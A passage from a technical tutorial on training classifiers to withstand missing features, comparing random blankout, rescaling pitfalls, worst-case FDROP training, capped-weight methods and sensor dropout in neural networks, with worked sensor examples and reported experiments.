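The term in brackets is the part of the label that remains, on average, for sensor 2 to predict after subtracting sensor 1's contribution. In ordinary training, sensor 1 is always present and the remainder is only 0.174. At q = 0.5, sensor 1 is absent half the time and the average remainder is 0.620, so sensor 2 gets a larger weight even though its readings are no better than before.

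Sutton, Sindelar and McCallum (2006), in *Reducing Weight Undertraining in Structured Discriminative Learning*, call what happens without such deletions "weight undertraining". A few strong features predict the labels so well that the weights of weaker features stay too small, even if the weaker features together would be just as informative. Unlike overfitting, in which a classifier fits chance patterns in the training data, undertraining gives too little weight to real relationships.

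The paper's example comes from Dean Pomerleau's 1995 account of teaching a neural network to steer a vehicle on a dirt road. The network drove well in one direction but swerved from side to side in the other. It had based its steering on a ditch that was always on the right during training, and had learned little about the edges of the road, which were harder to detect.

Sutton and colleagues reproduced the effect with logistic regression, a linear classifier. Each synthetic data set had 1,000 examples with ten weak features, whose sum determined the probability of each label. An eleventh, strong feature was a multiple of that sum plus a little noise. The larger the multiple, the more accuracy fell when the strong feature was missing at test time, even though the ten weak features still held all the information needed to predict the label.

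Their remedy, feature bagging, trains separate models on different groups of features and combines them. With the two sensors, a model using only sensor 1 would have a weight of 1/1.1 = 0.909, and a model using only sensor 2 would have a weight of 1/1.9 = 0.526. Blankout training gives the same two weights if its masks always delete exactly one sensor, but bagging then averages the two models, which halves both weights.

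Bagging raised the F1 score for finding names in news text from 85.45% to 86.61%. F1 combines the share of names found with the share of answers that were right. That test involved no feature deletion, so the evidence that undertraining harms a classifier after a deletion comes from the synthetic data. Van der Maaten and colleagues suggest that blankout, like bagging, prevents undertraining, and their deletion test on handwritten digits is consistent with this.

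### A penalty that adapts to the data

Blankout also acts as a form of regularization. With rescaled noise, the expected squared loss is the ordinary loss plus

q/(1−q) × Σ S_dd w_d²

The blankout penalty resembles the common penalty on squared weights, except that it multiplies each squared weight by the feature's average square. Recording a length in millimetres instead of metres makes the readings 1,000 times larger and the weight needed for the same predictions 1,000 times smaller. The common penalty on that weight becomes a million times smaller, while the blankout penalty stays the same. Adding noise of a fixed variance to every feature would give only the common penalty, because the size of that noise does not depend on the readings.

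Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, extended this analysis to logistic regression. They approximated the loss near each example's score by a parabola, which gives a penalty of about

½ × q/(1−q) × Σ_n p_n(1−p_n) Σ_d x_nd² w_d²

where n runs over the training examples and p_n is the predicted probability that example n is positive. The factor p_n(1−p_n) is 0.25 for a prediction of 50% and about 0.01 for a prediction of 99%, so confident predictions add little to the penalty. A word that is absent from a document has x_nd = 0 and adds nothing for that document. A rare word can therefore have a large weight at little cost, provided that it helps to produce a confident prediction whenever it appears.

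Wager and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with 50 useful features, each active in 4% of examples, and 1,000 useless features that were always active. They scaled all the features alike so that differences in units would not explain any advantage. With 75 training examples and a blankout rate of 0.9, blankout training reached 73% accuracy on test examples that contained a useful feature, compared with 66% for the common squared penalty. Over all test examples, the accuracies were 55% and 53%, because four fifths of the examples contained no useful feature and the classifiers could only guess.

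The approximate penalty underestimates the danger of putting a large weight on a rare word that may disappear. Suppose one feature supplies the entire score of 10 for a positive example. Rescaled blankout at q = 0.5 turns the score into 0 or 20 with equal probability, and the expected logistic loss is 0.347, nearly all of it from the cases with a score of 0. The quadratic approximation puts the loss at about 0.002, because the true loss is almost flat around a score of 10 and the approximation assumes the same small curvature all the way to 0. Jensen's inequality gives an upper bound of 0.405.

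Wager and colleagues observed a milder version of the error on newsgroup posts, where the approximation was accurate for most of the training and became slightly less so as the predictions grew very confident. They found that the approximation and the exact penalty gave similar classifiers, but they measured accuracy on complete documents. Random masks or Jensen's bound are safer when the classifier has to stay accurate after losing a dominant feature.

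Neither the exact penalty nor the approximation contains the labels, so unlabelled examples can help estimate it. Wager and colleagues tried this on six text data sets, each split equally into training, unlabelled and test documents. Without the unlabelled documents, dropout beat the common squared penalty on all six, by between 0.6 and 1.9 percentage points. Adding them improved five of the dropout results further and lowered the sixth from 81.23% to 80.33%. The running system that produces a failure log also provides plenty of unlabelled inputs, though inputs that already have gaps would distort the estimate.

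### The scaling trap

Rescaling the remaining features keeps the average input equal to the complete one, which suits a classifier that will receive complete inputs. Wager and colleagues show that, for logistic regression and related models, this justifies the common practice of training with noise and then predicting without it. But a classifier trained with rescaled blankout has learned from examples in which the remaining features are scaled up to compensate for the deleted ones, and this does not happen when a real sensor fails.

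Suppose plain blankout at q = 0.5 produced the alarm with weights (2, 2, 2) and a bias of −3. Under rescaled blankout, each surviving sensor in an emergency would read 2 instead of 1 during training. Weights of (1, 1, 1) with the same bias would then give the same training scores, so training would choose them unless a further penalty on the weights changed the balance. In use, each working sensor still reads 1 in an emergency. The rescaled alarm therefore scores 0 with all three sensors working, which is on the border between the classes, and −1 with one sensor missing. The plain alarm scores +3 and +1. The weights are in the same proportions in both alarms, but the rescaled alarm's bias was fitted to the larger sums in training.

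The two-sensor example has no bias, so rescaling cannot change its decisions, but it makes the scores too small. On ordinary readings, the rescaled weights (0.380, 0.163) give a squared loss of 0.724 when sensor 1 is missing, compared with 0.550 for the plain weights. Even with both sensors working, the loss is 0.247, compared with 0.161 for the plain weights.

Van der Maaten and colleagues point out that a classifier's decisions stay the same if noise shrinks the average input by some positive factor, because the sign of the score does not change. This holds only if the classifier has no bias term. Their own classifiers had a bias to which they did not apply noise, so shrinking the features would make the bias larger relative to the rest of the score.

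Rescaling distorts probabilities in a similar way. In logistic regression the score is the logarithm of the odds. If a plain classifier with no bias term gives an input a probability of 95%, rescaling at q = 0.5 halves the score and lowers the probability to 81%. When features fail at test time at the rate used in training, the plain classifier's probabilities are the ones that fit the inputs.

Plain blankout also has a scaling problem if the failure rate r differs from q. The features then contribute, on average, (1−r)/(1−q) times as much to the score as they did in training, which is twice as much when q = 0.5 and no features fail. Multiplying the weights by (1−q)/(1−r) restores the average contribution, and with r = 0 this gives the rescaled weights. However, this corrects only the average, and the best balance between the weights may also differ at the new rate.

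Centring the features and filling deleted values with zero removes part of the problem, because the best bias under squared loss is then the average label, whichever kind of blankout the engineer chose. Scores for individual cases are still too small after rescaled training, so the probabilities need checking on data with realistic deletions.

This mistake is easy to make because standard software rescales by default. The dropout layer in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, divides surviving values by 1−q during training and does nothing during prediction, so applying it to the input features gives rescaled blankout. Multiplying the layer's output by 1−q, during training only, gives plain blankout.

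## Training against the worst deletions

Blankout noise deletes features without regard to how much the classifier depends on them. Worst-case training instead assumes an adversary who knows the classifier and the correct label and, for each example, deletes the features whose loss will do the most damage. Globerson and Roweis chose this assumption because real deletions may not follow any random pattern picked in advance. It also supports a stronger guarantee, because a classifier that still gives the right answer after the most harmful loss of up to K features will give the right answer after any other loss of up to K features.

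### The adversary's choice

A classifier's margin on an example is its score multiplied by the label, which is +1 or −1. The margin is positive when the decision is correct, and it grows as the score moves further to the correct side. The hinge loss, which support vector machines (SVMs) use, is

max(0, 1 − margin)

A margin of 1 or more costs nothing, and each unit below 1 adds one unit of loss.

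FDROP, Globerson and Roweis's method, lets the adversary set up to K features of each example to zero. Because a linear score is a sum, feature j contributes y × w_j × x_j to the margin, and deleting the feature removes exactly that amount. The adversary therefore only has to sort the contributions and remove the K largest. If s is their sum, the worst-case hinge loss is

max(0, 1 − margin + s)

As in blankout training, the bias is exempt.

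The two alarms have weights (4, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 2), and both have a bias of −3. In an emergency, when all three sensors read 1, each has a margin of 3 and an ordinary hinge loss of 0, so complete data gives no reason to prefer either. With K = 1, the adversary removes a contribution of 4 from the first alarm, which lowers the margin to −1 and raises the loss to 2. It can remove only 2 from the second, which leaves a margin of 1 and a loss of 0.

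FDROP chooses the weights that minimize

½ × (sum of squared weights) + C × (sum of worst-case hinge losses)

where the constant C sets how heavily the losses count against the penalty on large weights. Suppose the alarm's training data contain only emergencies, in which every sensor reads 1, and ordinary cases, in which every sensor reads 0. With C large enough to bring all the losses to zero, the solutions are as follows.

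| K | Weights | Bias | Score in an emergency with 3, 2 and 1 sensors working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary SVM) | (0.67, 0.67, 0.67) | −1 | +1, +0.33, −0.33 |
| 1 | (1, 1, 1) | −1 | +2, +1, 0 |
| 2 | (2, 2, 2) | −1 | +5, +3, +1 |

The last row is the earlier alarm with the raised bias. A single false reading can set it off. FDROP's adversary only deletes readings, so training doesn't account for that risk. With K = 3 there is no useful solution, because the adversary can turn every emergency into (0, 0, 0).

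### From a game to a quadratic program

For fixed weights, the worst deletion can be found by sorting. Training is harder because the adversary's choice changes as the weights change. Writing a separate condition for every possible set of deletions is impractical, since an image of 784 pixels has more than 10⁷⁹ sets of 50 pixels. Globerson and Roweis avoid this by using duality, a technique that replaces a maximization problem with a minimization problem with the same answer.

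For any numbers c₁, …, c_d, the sum of the K largest equals the smallest value that the expression

K × z + Σ max(0, c_j − z)

can take as z varies. With contributions of 4, 1 and 1 and K = 1, the expression is 6 at z = 0, 4 at z = 1, 4 at z = 4 and 5 at z = 5. Its minimum is 4, the contribution that the adversary would remove.

The adversary's maximization has now become a minimization, so training can carry it out together with the choice of weights:

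minimize ½ Σ_j w_j² + C Σ_i ξ_i

subject to, for every example i and feature j,

ξ_i ≥ 0

ξ_i ≥ 1 − y_i × score_i + K z_i + Σ_j v_ij

v_ij ≥ 0

v_ij ≥ y_i w_j x_ij − z_i

Here ξ_i is the worst-case loss of example i, and v_ij replaces max(0, c_j − z). The problem is a quadratic program, meaning that it has a quadratic objective and linear constraints. It is also convex, so standard software can find its best solution. The version Globerson and Roweis print requires the adversary to delete exactly K features. Adding the constraint z_i ≥ 0 lets the adversary delete fewer, which matters only for examples in which fewer than K contributions are zero or positive.

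The drawback of this program is its size. It has a variable v_ij for every feature of every example, so the number of variables grows as O(nd) for n examples with d features. For 100 images of 784 pixels, that is 78,400 variables, while an ordinary SVM has about n + d, or 884. Globerson and Roweis considered the program feasible for roughly a thousand examples with a thousand features.

Their later chapter with Teo and Smola, in the book edited by Quiñonero Candela and colleagues, gives a method for larger problems. Each round deletes the K largest contributions from every example under the current weights, then computes the hinge loss and its slope on the altered examples. The slope gives a linear lower bound on the total loss. The next weights minimize the penalty plus the highest of the bounds collected so far. Each round takes time and memory proportional to nd, and the method converged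 within a few hundred rounds at most. It differs from blankout training only in how it updates the weights and in using the worst mask instead of a random one.

The weights that solve the program are a weighted sum of training examples with some features partly or fully removed. In the three-sensor alarm with K = 1, the contributions are tied, and the solution corresponds to removing one third of each sensor. Kernels, functions that compare whole inputs, are the usual way to make an SVM nonlinear. Because this method depends on individual features, Globerson and Roweis found no clear way to use kernels when the deletions change from one example to the next.

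FDROP's adversary can delete different features from each example, but a broken sensor's reading is missing from every input until someone repairs the sensor. Globerson and Roweis also considered an adversary who must delete the same K features from all examples. This is less pessimistic and the problem remains convex, but they knew no way to solve it except by trying every set of K features. In their experiments K often had to be about 10 or more, which made the search impractical. The search is practical when features fail in a few large groups, as with the two hubs described earlier. FDROP can also handle groups if the adversary compares the total contribution of each group instead of the contributions of single features.

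### FDROP in experiments

Globerson and Roweis first tested FDROP on synthetic examples with 20 features. The labeling rule gave the first feature a weight of 5 and each of the others a weight of −2. They trained with K = 1, then deleted the first feature from test examples with probabilities from 0 to 1. An ordinary SVM's error rose with this probability, while FDROP's stayed roughly constant. FDROP had been trained on the same deletion, because the adversary removed the first feature from every positive training example that contained it. The result confirms that the method works as designed, but it is little evidence of how the method handles other kinds of deletion.

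The next test used handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small grey-scale images. Globerson and Roweis selected the 12 pairs of digits on which an SVM had an error rate above 5%, such as 4 and 9 or 3 and 5. For each pair they trained on 50 images per digit and tested on 300 images, repeating this for 20 random selections of the data. They deleted between 0 and 150 of the 784 pixels at random from the test images and chose K separately for each deletion level. FDROP's error rose less than the SVM's as more pixels were deleted.

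The worst case is so severe because the adversary deletes the pixels that distinguish one digit from another. With K = 50, it made an eight look much like a five and turned a nine into something close to a seven. Random deletion rarely does this, because most pixels in a digit image are already zero and deleting them has no effect, while the adversary targets the inked ones. The best K was therefore much smaller than the number of deleted pixels at the higher deletion levels. For the digits 4 and 7 with 50 pixels deleted, it was 25.

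Two spam tests also used only 50 training emails each. On SpamBase, a public set of 4,601 emails with 57 features, FDROP had a lower error than the SVM even when no features were missing. Globerson and Roweis suggest that the emails had changed over time or that the SVM had overfitted the small sample. On 5,000 emails from one author's mailbox, with 185 terms, FDROP did better than the SVM until about 20 terms were missing. Beyond that point, both classifiers approached the 40% error that would result from labelling every email legitimate.

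The chapter with Teo and Smola reports a larger spam test. The training set held 4,000 emails from one inbox and the test set 7,500 emails from three others, with a vocabulary of 206,908 words. The quadratic program would have needed more than 800 million variables, so the test used the faster method. FDROP with K = 14 classified 86.63% of the emails correctly and had an AUC of 94.03%, compared with 77.20% and 90.02% for the SVM. The gain came from coping with a change of inbox, since nobody deleted any words from these emails. Some words that indicated spam in one person's mail are rarer in another's.

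According to the same chapter, the adversary can be too strong. FDROP may do worse than an ordinary SVM if no features go missing, or if the training set is large enough to make overfitting unlikely. Including K = 0 among the values tried on held-out data protects against this, provided that the held-out data resemble the inputs the classifier receives in use.

Teo, Globerson, Roweis and Smola extended the idea in *Convex Learning with Invariances*. Their adversary can apply other changes that should leave the label the same, such as small rotations of an image. One version multiplies features by a factor between a minimum and a maximum instead of deleting them. In the chapter's experiments, this version classified spam better than both FDROP and an SVM. An adversary who can only weaken features may be more realistic where complete loss is rare.

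### Importance values and a cap on the weights

FDROP limits the number of features the adversary can delete, so a corner pixel counts as much as a central one. Dekel and colleagues instead give each feature an importance value v_j and let the adversary delete any set of features whose total value is at most N. Despite the name, a high value makes a feature harder to delete. This suits a system built with better sensors for the most important readings. In their earlier conference paper, they suggest that the value could instead be the cost of obtaining a feature, such as the price of a medical test.

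Let V be the total value of all features, and let P = V − N be the value that must survive. For every permitted set J of surviving features, training asks for

y × (b + Σ_{j in J} w_j x_j) ≥ V(J)/P − ξ

where V(J) is the total value of the survivors and ξ is the loss. When survivors worth only P remain, the required margin is 1. It rises as more features survive, so training also asks for greater confidence on less damaged inputs. FDROP has no such requirement. For the alarm, with a value of 1 for each sensor and N = 1, the required margin is 1 with two sensors working and 1.5 with all three. The weights (2, 2, 2) give margins of 1 and 3 in an emergency and meet both conditions.

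Dekel and colleagues' other change is to replace the penalty on the sum of squared weights with a cap, C, on the size of the largest weight. This C is a different constant from FDROP's. Weights below the cap add no penalty, so training no longer favors small weights on weak features. If the alarm's three weights must add up to 6, a cap of 2 permits only (2, 2, 2), while a cap of 4 also permits (4, 1, 1). The cap also directly limits the damage from deletion, because losing one feature can lower the margin by at most C if readings lie between −1 and 1.

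Replacing the squares with a cap turns the training problem into a linear program, meaning that its objective and constraints are linear. The full program has a constraint for each combination of example and permitted deletion. Duality again gives a smaller program, whose size in variables and constraints is proportional to the number of examples times the number of features. The smaller program is exact if every importance value is 0 or 1 and N is a whole number. Otherwise, if inputs are scaled to a size of at most 1, its best average loss exceeds the true optimum by at most C. This bound is of little use when C is large compared with the losses.

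Dekel and colleagues wrote a special solver whose running time grows in proportion to the number of examples and to the square of the number of features. For MNIST it still required a server with 16 GB of memory. They therefore offered a second algorithm, based on the Perceptron, a method from 1958 that corrects the weights after one example at a time:

1. Start with all weights and the bias at zero.
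2. Take the next example and delete the permitted set of features that gives the largest loss.
3. If the loss is positive, add τ × y × x_j to the weight of each surviving feature and τ × y to the bias, where τ is a fixed step size. Leave the weights of the deleted features alone.
4. Reset any weight or bias above C to C, and any below −C to −C.
5. After the last example, average the weights and biases from all the rounds.

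Step 3 counteracts weight undertraining in much the same way as blankout noise. When a strong feature is deleted, the example updates only the weights of the weaker features. The algorithm needs to hold only one example in memory at a time. Dekel and colleagues found it somewhat less accurate than the linear program when features were missing, but more accurate when random noise replaced them.

Both algorithms come with risk bounds, which limit the loss on new examples even after the adversary has deleted features from them. Such bounds normally require training and test data from the same distribution. Here they hold because training simulates the adversary, and because the complete examples still come from one distribution. For the Perceptron version, with m examples and n features, the expected worst-case hinge loss exceeds that of the best capped classifier by at most

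(3C + V/P) × √(2(n + 1 + ln(2/δ))/m)

with probability at least 1 − δ. The bound also assumes that the absolute values of each example's features add up to no more than 1.

The guarantee is too loose to certify a typical system. With 784 features, 10,000 examples, a cap of 1, a budget of 20% of the total value and 95% confidence, the formula gives 1.69, while an error rate can be at most 1. Reducing this to 0.1 would take about 2.8 million examples. The formula is more useful for showing how the need for data grows with the number of features, since the extra loss shrinks as the ratio of examples to features rises.

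### Results with more and less redundancy

Dekel and colleagues tested their linear program on 1,000 synthetic examples with 20 ordinary features, flipping a fifth of the labels at random. They then added two features that each equalled the final label. With one copy missing at test time, both the SVM and the linear program made no errors. With both missing, the SVM's error rose to 47.7%, close to guessing, because it had put nearly all its weight on the copies. The linear program's error was 22%, slightly above the best possible. They had given it an importance value of 10 for each copy and a budget of 20, so its training covered the loss of both.

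On real data, they compared their algorithms with an ordinary SVM and with TGRS, a version of FDROP that they trained by the faster approach of Teo and colleagues. The test adversary had access to each classifier's weights and deleted the features whose removal did the most damage, until it reached its limit on deletions. They averaged the digit results over all 45 pairs of digits.

| Data | Examples | Features | Against the SVM | Against TGRS |
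|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tumours | 569 | 10 | Better | About the same |
| Spam | 4,601 | 57 | Better | About the same |
| USPS digits | 9,298 | 256 | Better | Better |
| MNIST digits | 70,000 | 784 | Better | Better |

Dekel and colleagues attribute the ties to low redundancy. When features share little information, a better method gains little by spreading weight across them. Neighbouring pixels share a lot of information, which leaves more room for improvement. This explanation is plausible but incomplete. In another of their synthetic tests, any three of the 40 features were enough to separate the classes before noise was added, yet the linear program still did no better than TGRS when features were missing.

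The importance values may account for part of the gain on digits. Dekel and colleagues set each feature's value by splitting the feature at its best single threshold and measuring how much information the result gave about the label. The linear program used these values in training and the same values constrained the test adversary, whereas FDROP's original design treats all features alike. When they gave every MNIST pixel a value of 1, the adversary ruined all the classifiers even with a small budget. The improvement on MNIST therefore applies to systems whose most informative pixels are hard to lose, and it could be smaller for a camera whose pixels all fail equally often.

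### Random and worst-case training compared

van der Maaten and colleagues compared MCF, which trains on the average over random deletions, with FDROP on the full MNIST data, using 60,000 training and 10,000 test images. They deleted each test pixel at random with a given probability, and they tuned every method separately for each deletion level. With half of the pixels missing, MCF improved on ordinary training by 40% for quadratic loss, 47% for exponential loss and 60% for logistic loss. Logistic loss with MCF also beat FDROP at every deletion level. They concluded that it is better to prepare for the average case than for the worst.

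The experiment cannot support such a general conclusion. The test deleted pixels independently and at random, which MCF assumes but FDROP is not designed for. In Dekel and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, an adversary chose the test deletions, and none of the competing methods trained on random ones. In both studies, the new method was designed for the kind of deletion used in the test.

The methods also used different loss functions. MCF's winner used logistic loss, while FDROP uses hinge loss. MCF with quadratic or exponential loss trained on the same kind of random deletions, but beat FDROP only when many pixels were missing. Van der Maaten and colleagues explain that these losses suit linear classifiers less well. The logistic version's advantage over FDROP may therefore be partly due to its loss. Even without training for deletions, hinge loss did surprisingly well on this data,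 and FDROP improved on it only modestly.

Separating the two causes requires testing random deletion with hinge loss, the combination used in Chen and colleagues' SVM method described earlier. In *Dropout Training for SVMs with Data Augmentation*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2015) extended that method to classifiers with one hidden layer and included a test in the nightmare setting. They report that dropout training was effective there compared with strong competitors, so the benefit of random deletion does not seem to depend on logistic loss.

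This example compares plain blankout with FDROP under the same loss and penalty, so that only the deletions differ. Suppose two sensors each read +1 or −1, and a missing reading becomes 0. Sensor 1 always matches the label, while sensor 2 matches it 80% of the time. The classifier has no bias term, and training minimizes the average hinge loss plus 0.05 × (w₁² + w₂²). Plain blankout at q = 0.1 gives the weights (1, 0), and FDROP with K = 1 gives (1, 1). The table shows the error rates if the classifier guesses whenever the score is 0.

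| Test condition | Blankout, q = 0.1 | FDROP, K = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both sensors working | 0% | 10% |
| Sensor 1 missing | 50% | 20% |
| Sensor 2 missing | 0% | 0% |
| Each sensor failing 10% of the time | 5% | 10.4% |
| Adversary deletes one sensor per case | 50% | 20% |

Under blankout, sensor 1 is missing too rarely for a large weight on sensor 2 to reduce the loss by more than it adds to the penalty. FDROP's adversary always deletes sensor 1 when the two disagree, so the classifier has to learn from sensor 2. But FDROP also gives sensor 1 no more weight than sensor 2, because the adversary would cancel any extra weight by deleting sensor 1. When both sensors work but disagree, their equal weights cancel and the score is 0, so the classifier has to guess even though sensor 1 is right.

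Each method does better in the test that matches its training, even though both use the same loss. The gap also depends on how much each method deletes. At q = 0.5, blankout gives the same weights as FDROP, (1, 1). A comparison between random and worst-case training can therefore depend as much on the rate and the cap as on the difference between averages and worst cases.

Van der Maaten and colleagues also argue that worst-case deletion is much rarer in practice than random deletion, and Chen and colleagues call it unlikely. That is reasonable for dead pixels and search features that time out, but neither study measured how often it holds. The argument is weaker for spam filters, where people change their messages to get past the classifier.

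### A game in which random deletion is the worst case

*Dropout Training is Distributionally Robust Optimal* (Blanchet, Kang and colleagues, 2020) proves that for generalized linear models, a family that includes linear and logistic regression, random deletion can itself be the worst an adversary can do if the adversary chooses from a set of probability distributions. Training that prepares for such a set is called "distributionally robust". FDROP instead prepares for a set of individual deletions.

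In this game the adversary multiplies each feature by a random factor. It can use any distribution for each factor, as long as the factors are independent of one another, lie between 0 and 1/(1−q), and each have a mean of 1. It does the most harm by making each factor 0 with probability q and 1/(1−q) otherwise, which is rescaled blankout.

These losses are convex functions of the score, and the score changes linearly with each factor. Spreading a factor's values further apart around the same average can therefore raise the average loss but never lower it. The widest possible spread puts all the probability at the two ends of the permitted range.

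Hinge loss is also convex, so it can illustrate the argument. Suppose a single feature contributes 2 to the margin and q = 0.5, so the factor lies between 0 and 2. A constant factor of 1 gives a margin of 2 and no loss. Factors of 0.5 and 1.5 with equal probability give margins of 1 and 3, and the loss is still zero. Factors of 0 and 2 with equal probability give margins of 0 and 4, and the average loss rises to 0.5.

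The two ends are worst for every choice of weights, so seeing the classifier doesn't help the adversary. It helps FDROP's adversary a great deal, because that adversary uses the weights and the label to choose which features to delete. It can also delete several related features together, which the independence rule forbids in the other game. But it can delete at most K features per example, while random deletion has no fixed limit and occasionally removes all of them.

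The result also gives random training a guarantee against noise other than random deletion. On the same examples, the average loss under rescaled blankout is at least as high as the average loss under any milder noise that obeys the rules. An ordinary sensor failure does not obey them, because it lowers the average reading without scaling up the readings that survive.

The argument carries over to plain blankout if the factors lie between 0 and 1 and average 1−q. Complete loss with probability q then gives an expected loss at least as high as any gradual fault that reduces readings to the same average. A classifier trained with plain blankout at q = 0.5 is therefore also prepared for sensors that fade independently to half their normal readings. This guarantee does not cover a hub failure that disables four sensors together, or failures that depend on the input.

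### Matching the training to the failures

Training with random deletion suits systems where failures are unrelated to the classifier's weights and the logs record how often they occur. It takes much less computation than FDROP and minimizes the average loss, which is usually what matters in such systems.

Worst-case training fits when someone may delete features deliberately, or when the number of missing features has a reliable limit but their pattern is unknown. A spammer is the standard example, though an imperfect one. According to the chapter with Teo and Smola, spammers may not know the filter's details, and they also add innocent words and change spellings. FDROP therefore assumes an adversary who is better than a real spammer at removing words but can't add or respell them.

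A limit on the number of deletions can also protect against failures that coincide with the important cases. In the earlier example, heat makes each sensor fail 40% of the time in a fire, and blankout at the overall failure rate would not prepare the alarm for this. FDROP does not use the failure rate. With K = 2, it gives the alarm that needs only one working sensor, which misses a fire only when all three fail, or 6.4% of the time. The earlier alarm with equal weights missed the 35% of fires in which two or more sensors fail. With K = 1, FDROP's guarantee would not apply to those fires.

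The cap K therefore has to be chosen as carefully as a blankout rate. If 20 features each fail independently 5% of the time, at most three are missing from 98.4% of inputs, so K = 3 covers nearly all of them. If the features fail in groups of four, K = 3 does not cover even one group failure. But raising K to be safe can cause other errors, as the false alarms at K = 2 and the 10% error on complete inputs in the two-sensor example show.

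## Neural networks, tree ensembles and whole-sensor failures

Random deletion is easier to use with neural networks than the exact averages and quadratic programs are, because it changes only the training inputs. A neural network passes its inputs through layers of units. Each unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the inputs, as a linear classifier does, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. Units in later layers do the same with the previous layer's outputs.

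### The training step

For each batch of complete examples:

1. Leave some of the examples complete. For each of the others, draw a failure pattern from the description of the expected failures, such as the loss of every sensor on one hub.
2. Replace everything the failed sensors supply with the live system's fill value. This includes every time step they miss and every feature that the software computes from their readings.
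3. Set the missingness flag of each replaced feature to 1 and all other flags to 0. Leave the flags out if the live system cannot detect the failure.
4. Compute the loss against the original labels and update the weights.

The second step matters when one sensor supplies several features, such as its latest reading, an hourly mean and an hourly maximum. Deleting each feature independently with probability 0.2 removes all three in only 0.8% of examples. In another 48%, one or two are missing and the network can estimate them from what remains, but a real failure would remove all three. Deletion should also come before any processing that mixes sensors. If the software divides each recording by the largest reading on any channel, a dead channel can change the scale of all the others, and the training data should include this effect.

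Leaving some examples complete matters most when there are many features. Deleting each feature independently with probability 0.1 leaves 43% of examples intact with 8 features, but only 0.3% with 54. If the system usually works, a network trained this way on 54 features would hardly ever train on the complete inputs it will usually receive. Drawing whole failure patterns at their real frequencies avoids this, because most examples then stay complete.

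The group of features to delete can be as large as a modality, meaning a kind of input such as sound or video. In 2014, Neverova, Wolf and colleagues dropped whole modalities in ModDrop, a method for recognizing gestures from video, depth images, body pose and sound. Shi, Hsu and colleagues published the speech model AV-HuBERT in 2022. Its training randomly drops either the sound or the video of the speaker's lips, which keeps the model from relying on sound alone.

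### Hidden units

Dropout usually deletes units inside the network, called hidden units, and standard software switches it off at prediction time. It helps reduce overfitting but does not simulate a sensor failure. Suppose ten hidden units all rely mainly on sensor 1. If dropout deletes five of them, the other five still receive the sensor's reading, but if sensor 1 fails, all ten lose their main input.

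Kurosawa's sensor experiment happens to test this difference. Its most elaborate network, CEPHALON, has eight parallel branches and three output stages, which are switched off at random during training. Kurosawa trained one version this way without ever deleting a sensor channel, and the training did not make it robust to missing inputs. Its AUC was still 0.997 after it lost a branch, but fell to 0.741 after it lost four of its eight sensor channels (0.5 is equivalent to guessing).

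### Eight sensor channels

Kurosawa's 28,462 short recordings came from three sources: 8,332 from a Japanese seismic network, 994 from an optical fibre that senses vibration along a borehole in Utah, and 19,136 from a database of machine faults. Sensor dropout, the random zeroing described earlier, always left at least one of the eight channels in place. The tests deleted random sets of channels and averaged the results.

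| Network | Sensor dropout in training | AUC, no channels lost | AUC, four lost | AUC, seven lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEPHALON | No | 1.000 | 0.741 | 0.543 |
| CEPHALON | Yes | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.586 |
| Convolutional | Yes | 0.999 | 0.986 | 0.744 |
| Temporal convolutional | Yes | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.750 |
| Small Transformer | Yes | 0.991 | 0.899 | 0.698 |

Sensor dropout recovered most of the performance CEPHALON had lost with four channels missing, without measurably reducing its performance on complete recordings. Kurosawa concludes that this tolerance comes from the training and that any of the networks can acquire it. The comparison supports attributing the tolerance to training only for CEPHALON, because the simpler networks were all trained with sensor dropout and might have tolerated the loss without it. Kurosawa also reports no repeated training runs, so the table does not show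 how much the figures would vary between runs.

Sensor dropout helped CEPHALON very little when seven channels were missing. At a rate of 0.2, training deletes exactly four channels in 4.6% of examples but seven in only about one in 12,000, so the network was almost never trained on a single channel. This cannot fully explain the result, because the two convolutional networks trained at the same rate and scored about 0.75. Kurosawa advises caution with this condition because one channel holds so little information.

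The lower scores may also partly reflect the mixture of sources. About 80% of the machine recordings in the test set contain an event, compared with 39% of the seismic recordings. If the overall AUC pools all test recordings, a model that recognized only the source of each recording, and ranked machine above fibre and fibre above seismic, would score about 0.70. The scores of 0.741 and 0.750 are therefore hard to interpret, but 0.982 is far too high to come from recognizing the source alone.

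The test deletes channels independently, so it simulates some faults better than others. Each fibre channel in this data summarizes one stretch of the cable. A break would cut off the signal from every stretch beyond it, and independent deletion seldom produces that pattern.

Kurosawa argues more broadly that tolerance of lost sensors and tolerance of weak signals are different properties, because a lost channel leaves the others as informative as before, while noise can damage all eight at once. The temporal convolutional network's results fit this account. It was the best of the four models with four channels missing but the worst in the noise test described earlier.

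The paper's summary goes further and attributes the two properties to "distinct causes". The results only partly support this, since sensor dropout improved both properties in CEPHALON. Running CEPHALON with only one branch and one output stage lowered its AUC under noise from 0.899 to 0.853, so redundancy was not the main reason for its advantage over the convolutional networks. Kurosawa suspects that the training works together with CEPHALON's more flexible early layers, but did not test those layers separately.

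### Zeros, flags and learned mask values

Kurosawa's networks received a zero for each deleted channel and no other sign of the failure. When features are centred, zero is also the average reading, so the network cannot always tell a dead sensor from a working one. One alternative is a missingness flag, an extra input for each feature that is 1 if the feature is missing and 0 otherwise. Another is a learned mask value, a number or vector that replaces the missing feature and is trained along with the weights. Both alternatives require the live system to detect the failure.

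A linear classifier gains little from flags, because each flag can only raise or lower the score by a fixed amount. In the earlier example of two sensors of unequal quality, the best weight on sensor 2 is 0.092 when both sensors work and 0.526 when it works alone. A flag for sensor 1 cannot change one weight into the other. A network with a hidden layer can do so using ReLU units, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Let m₁ be the flag for sensor 1 and C a number larger than any reading of sensor 2. Then

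ReLU(x₂ + C·m₁ − C) − ReLU(−x₂ + C·m₁ − C)

equals x₂ when sensor 1 is missing and zero when it is present. Adding 0.434 times this expression to the score raises the weight on sensor 2 from 0.092 to 0.526 exactly when needed. With a similar correction for sensor 1, the average squared loss when each sensor fails half the time is 0.412, compared with 0.457 for the best single set of weights. The gain depends on training with enough failures for the network to find such a combination.

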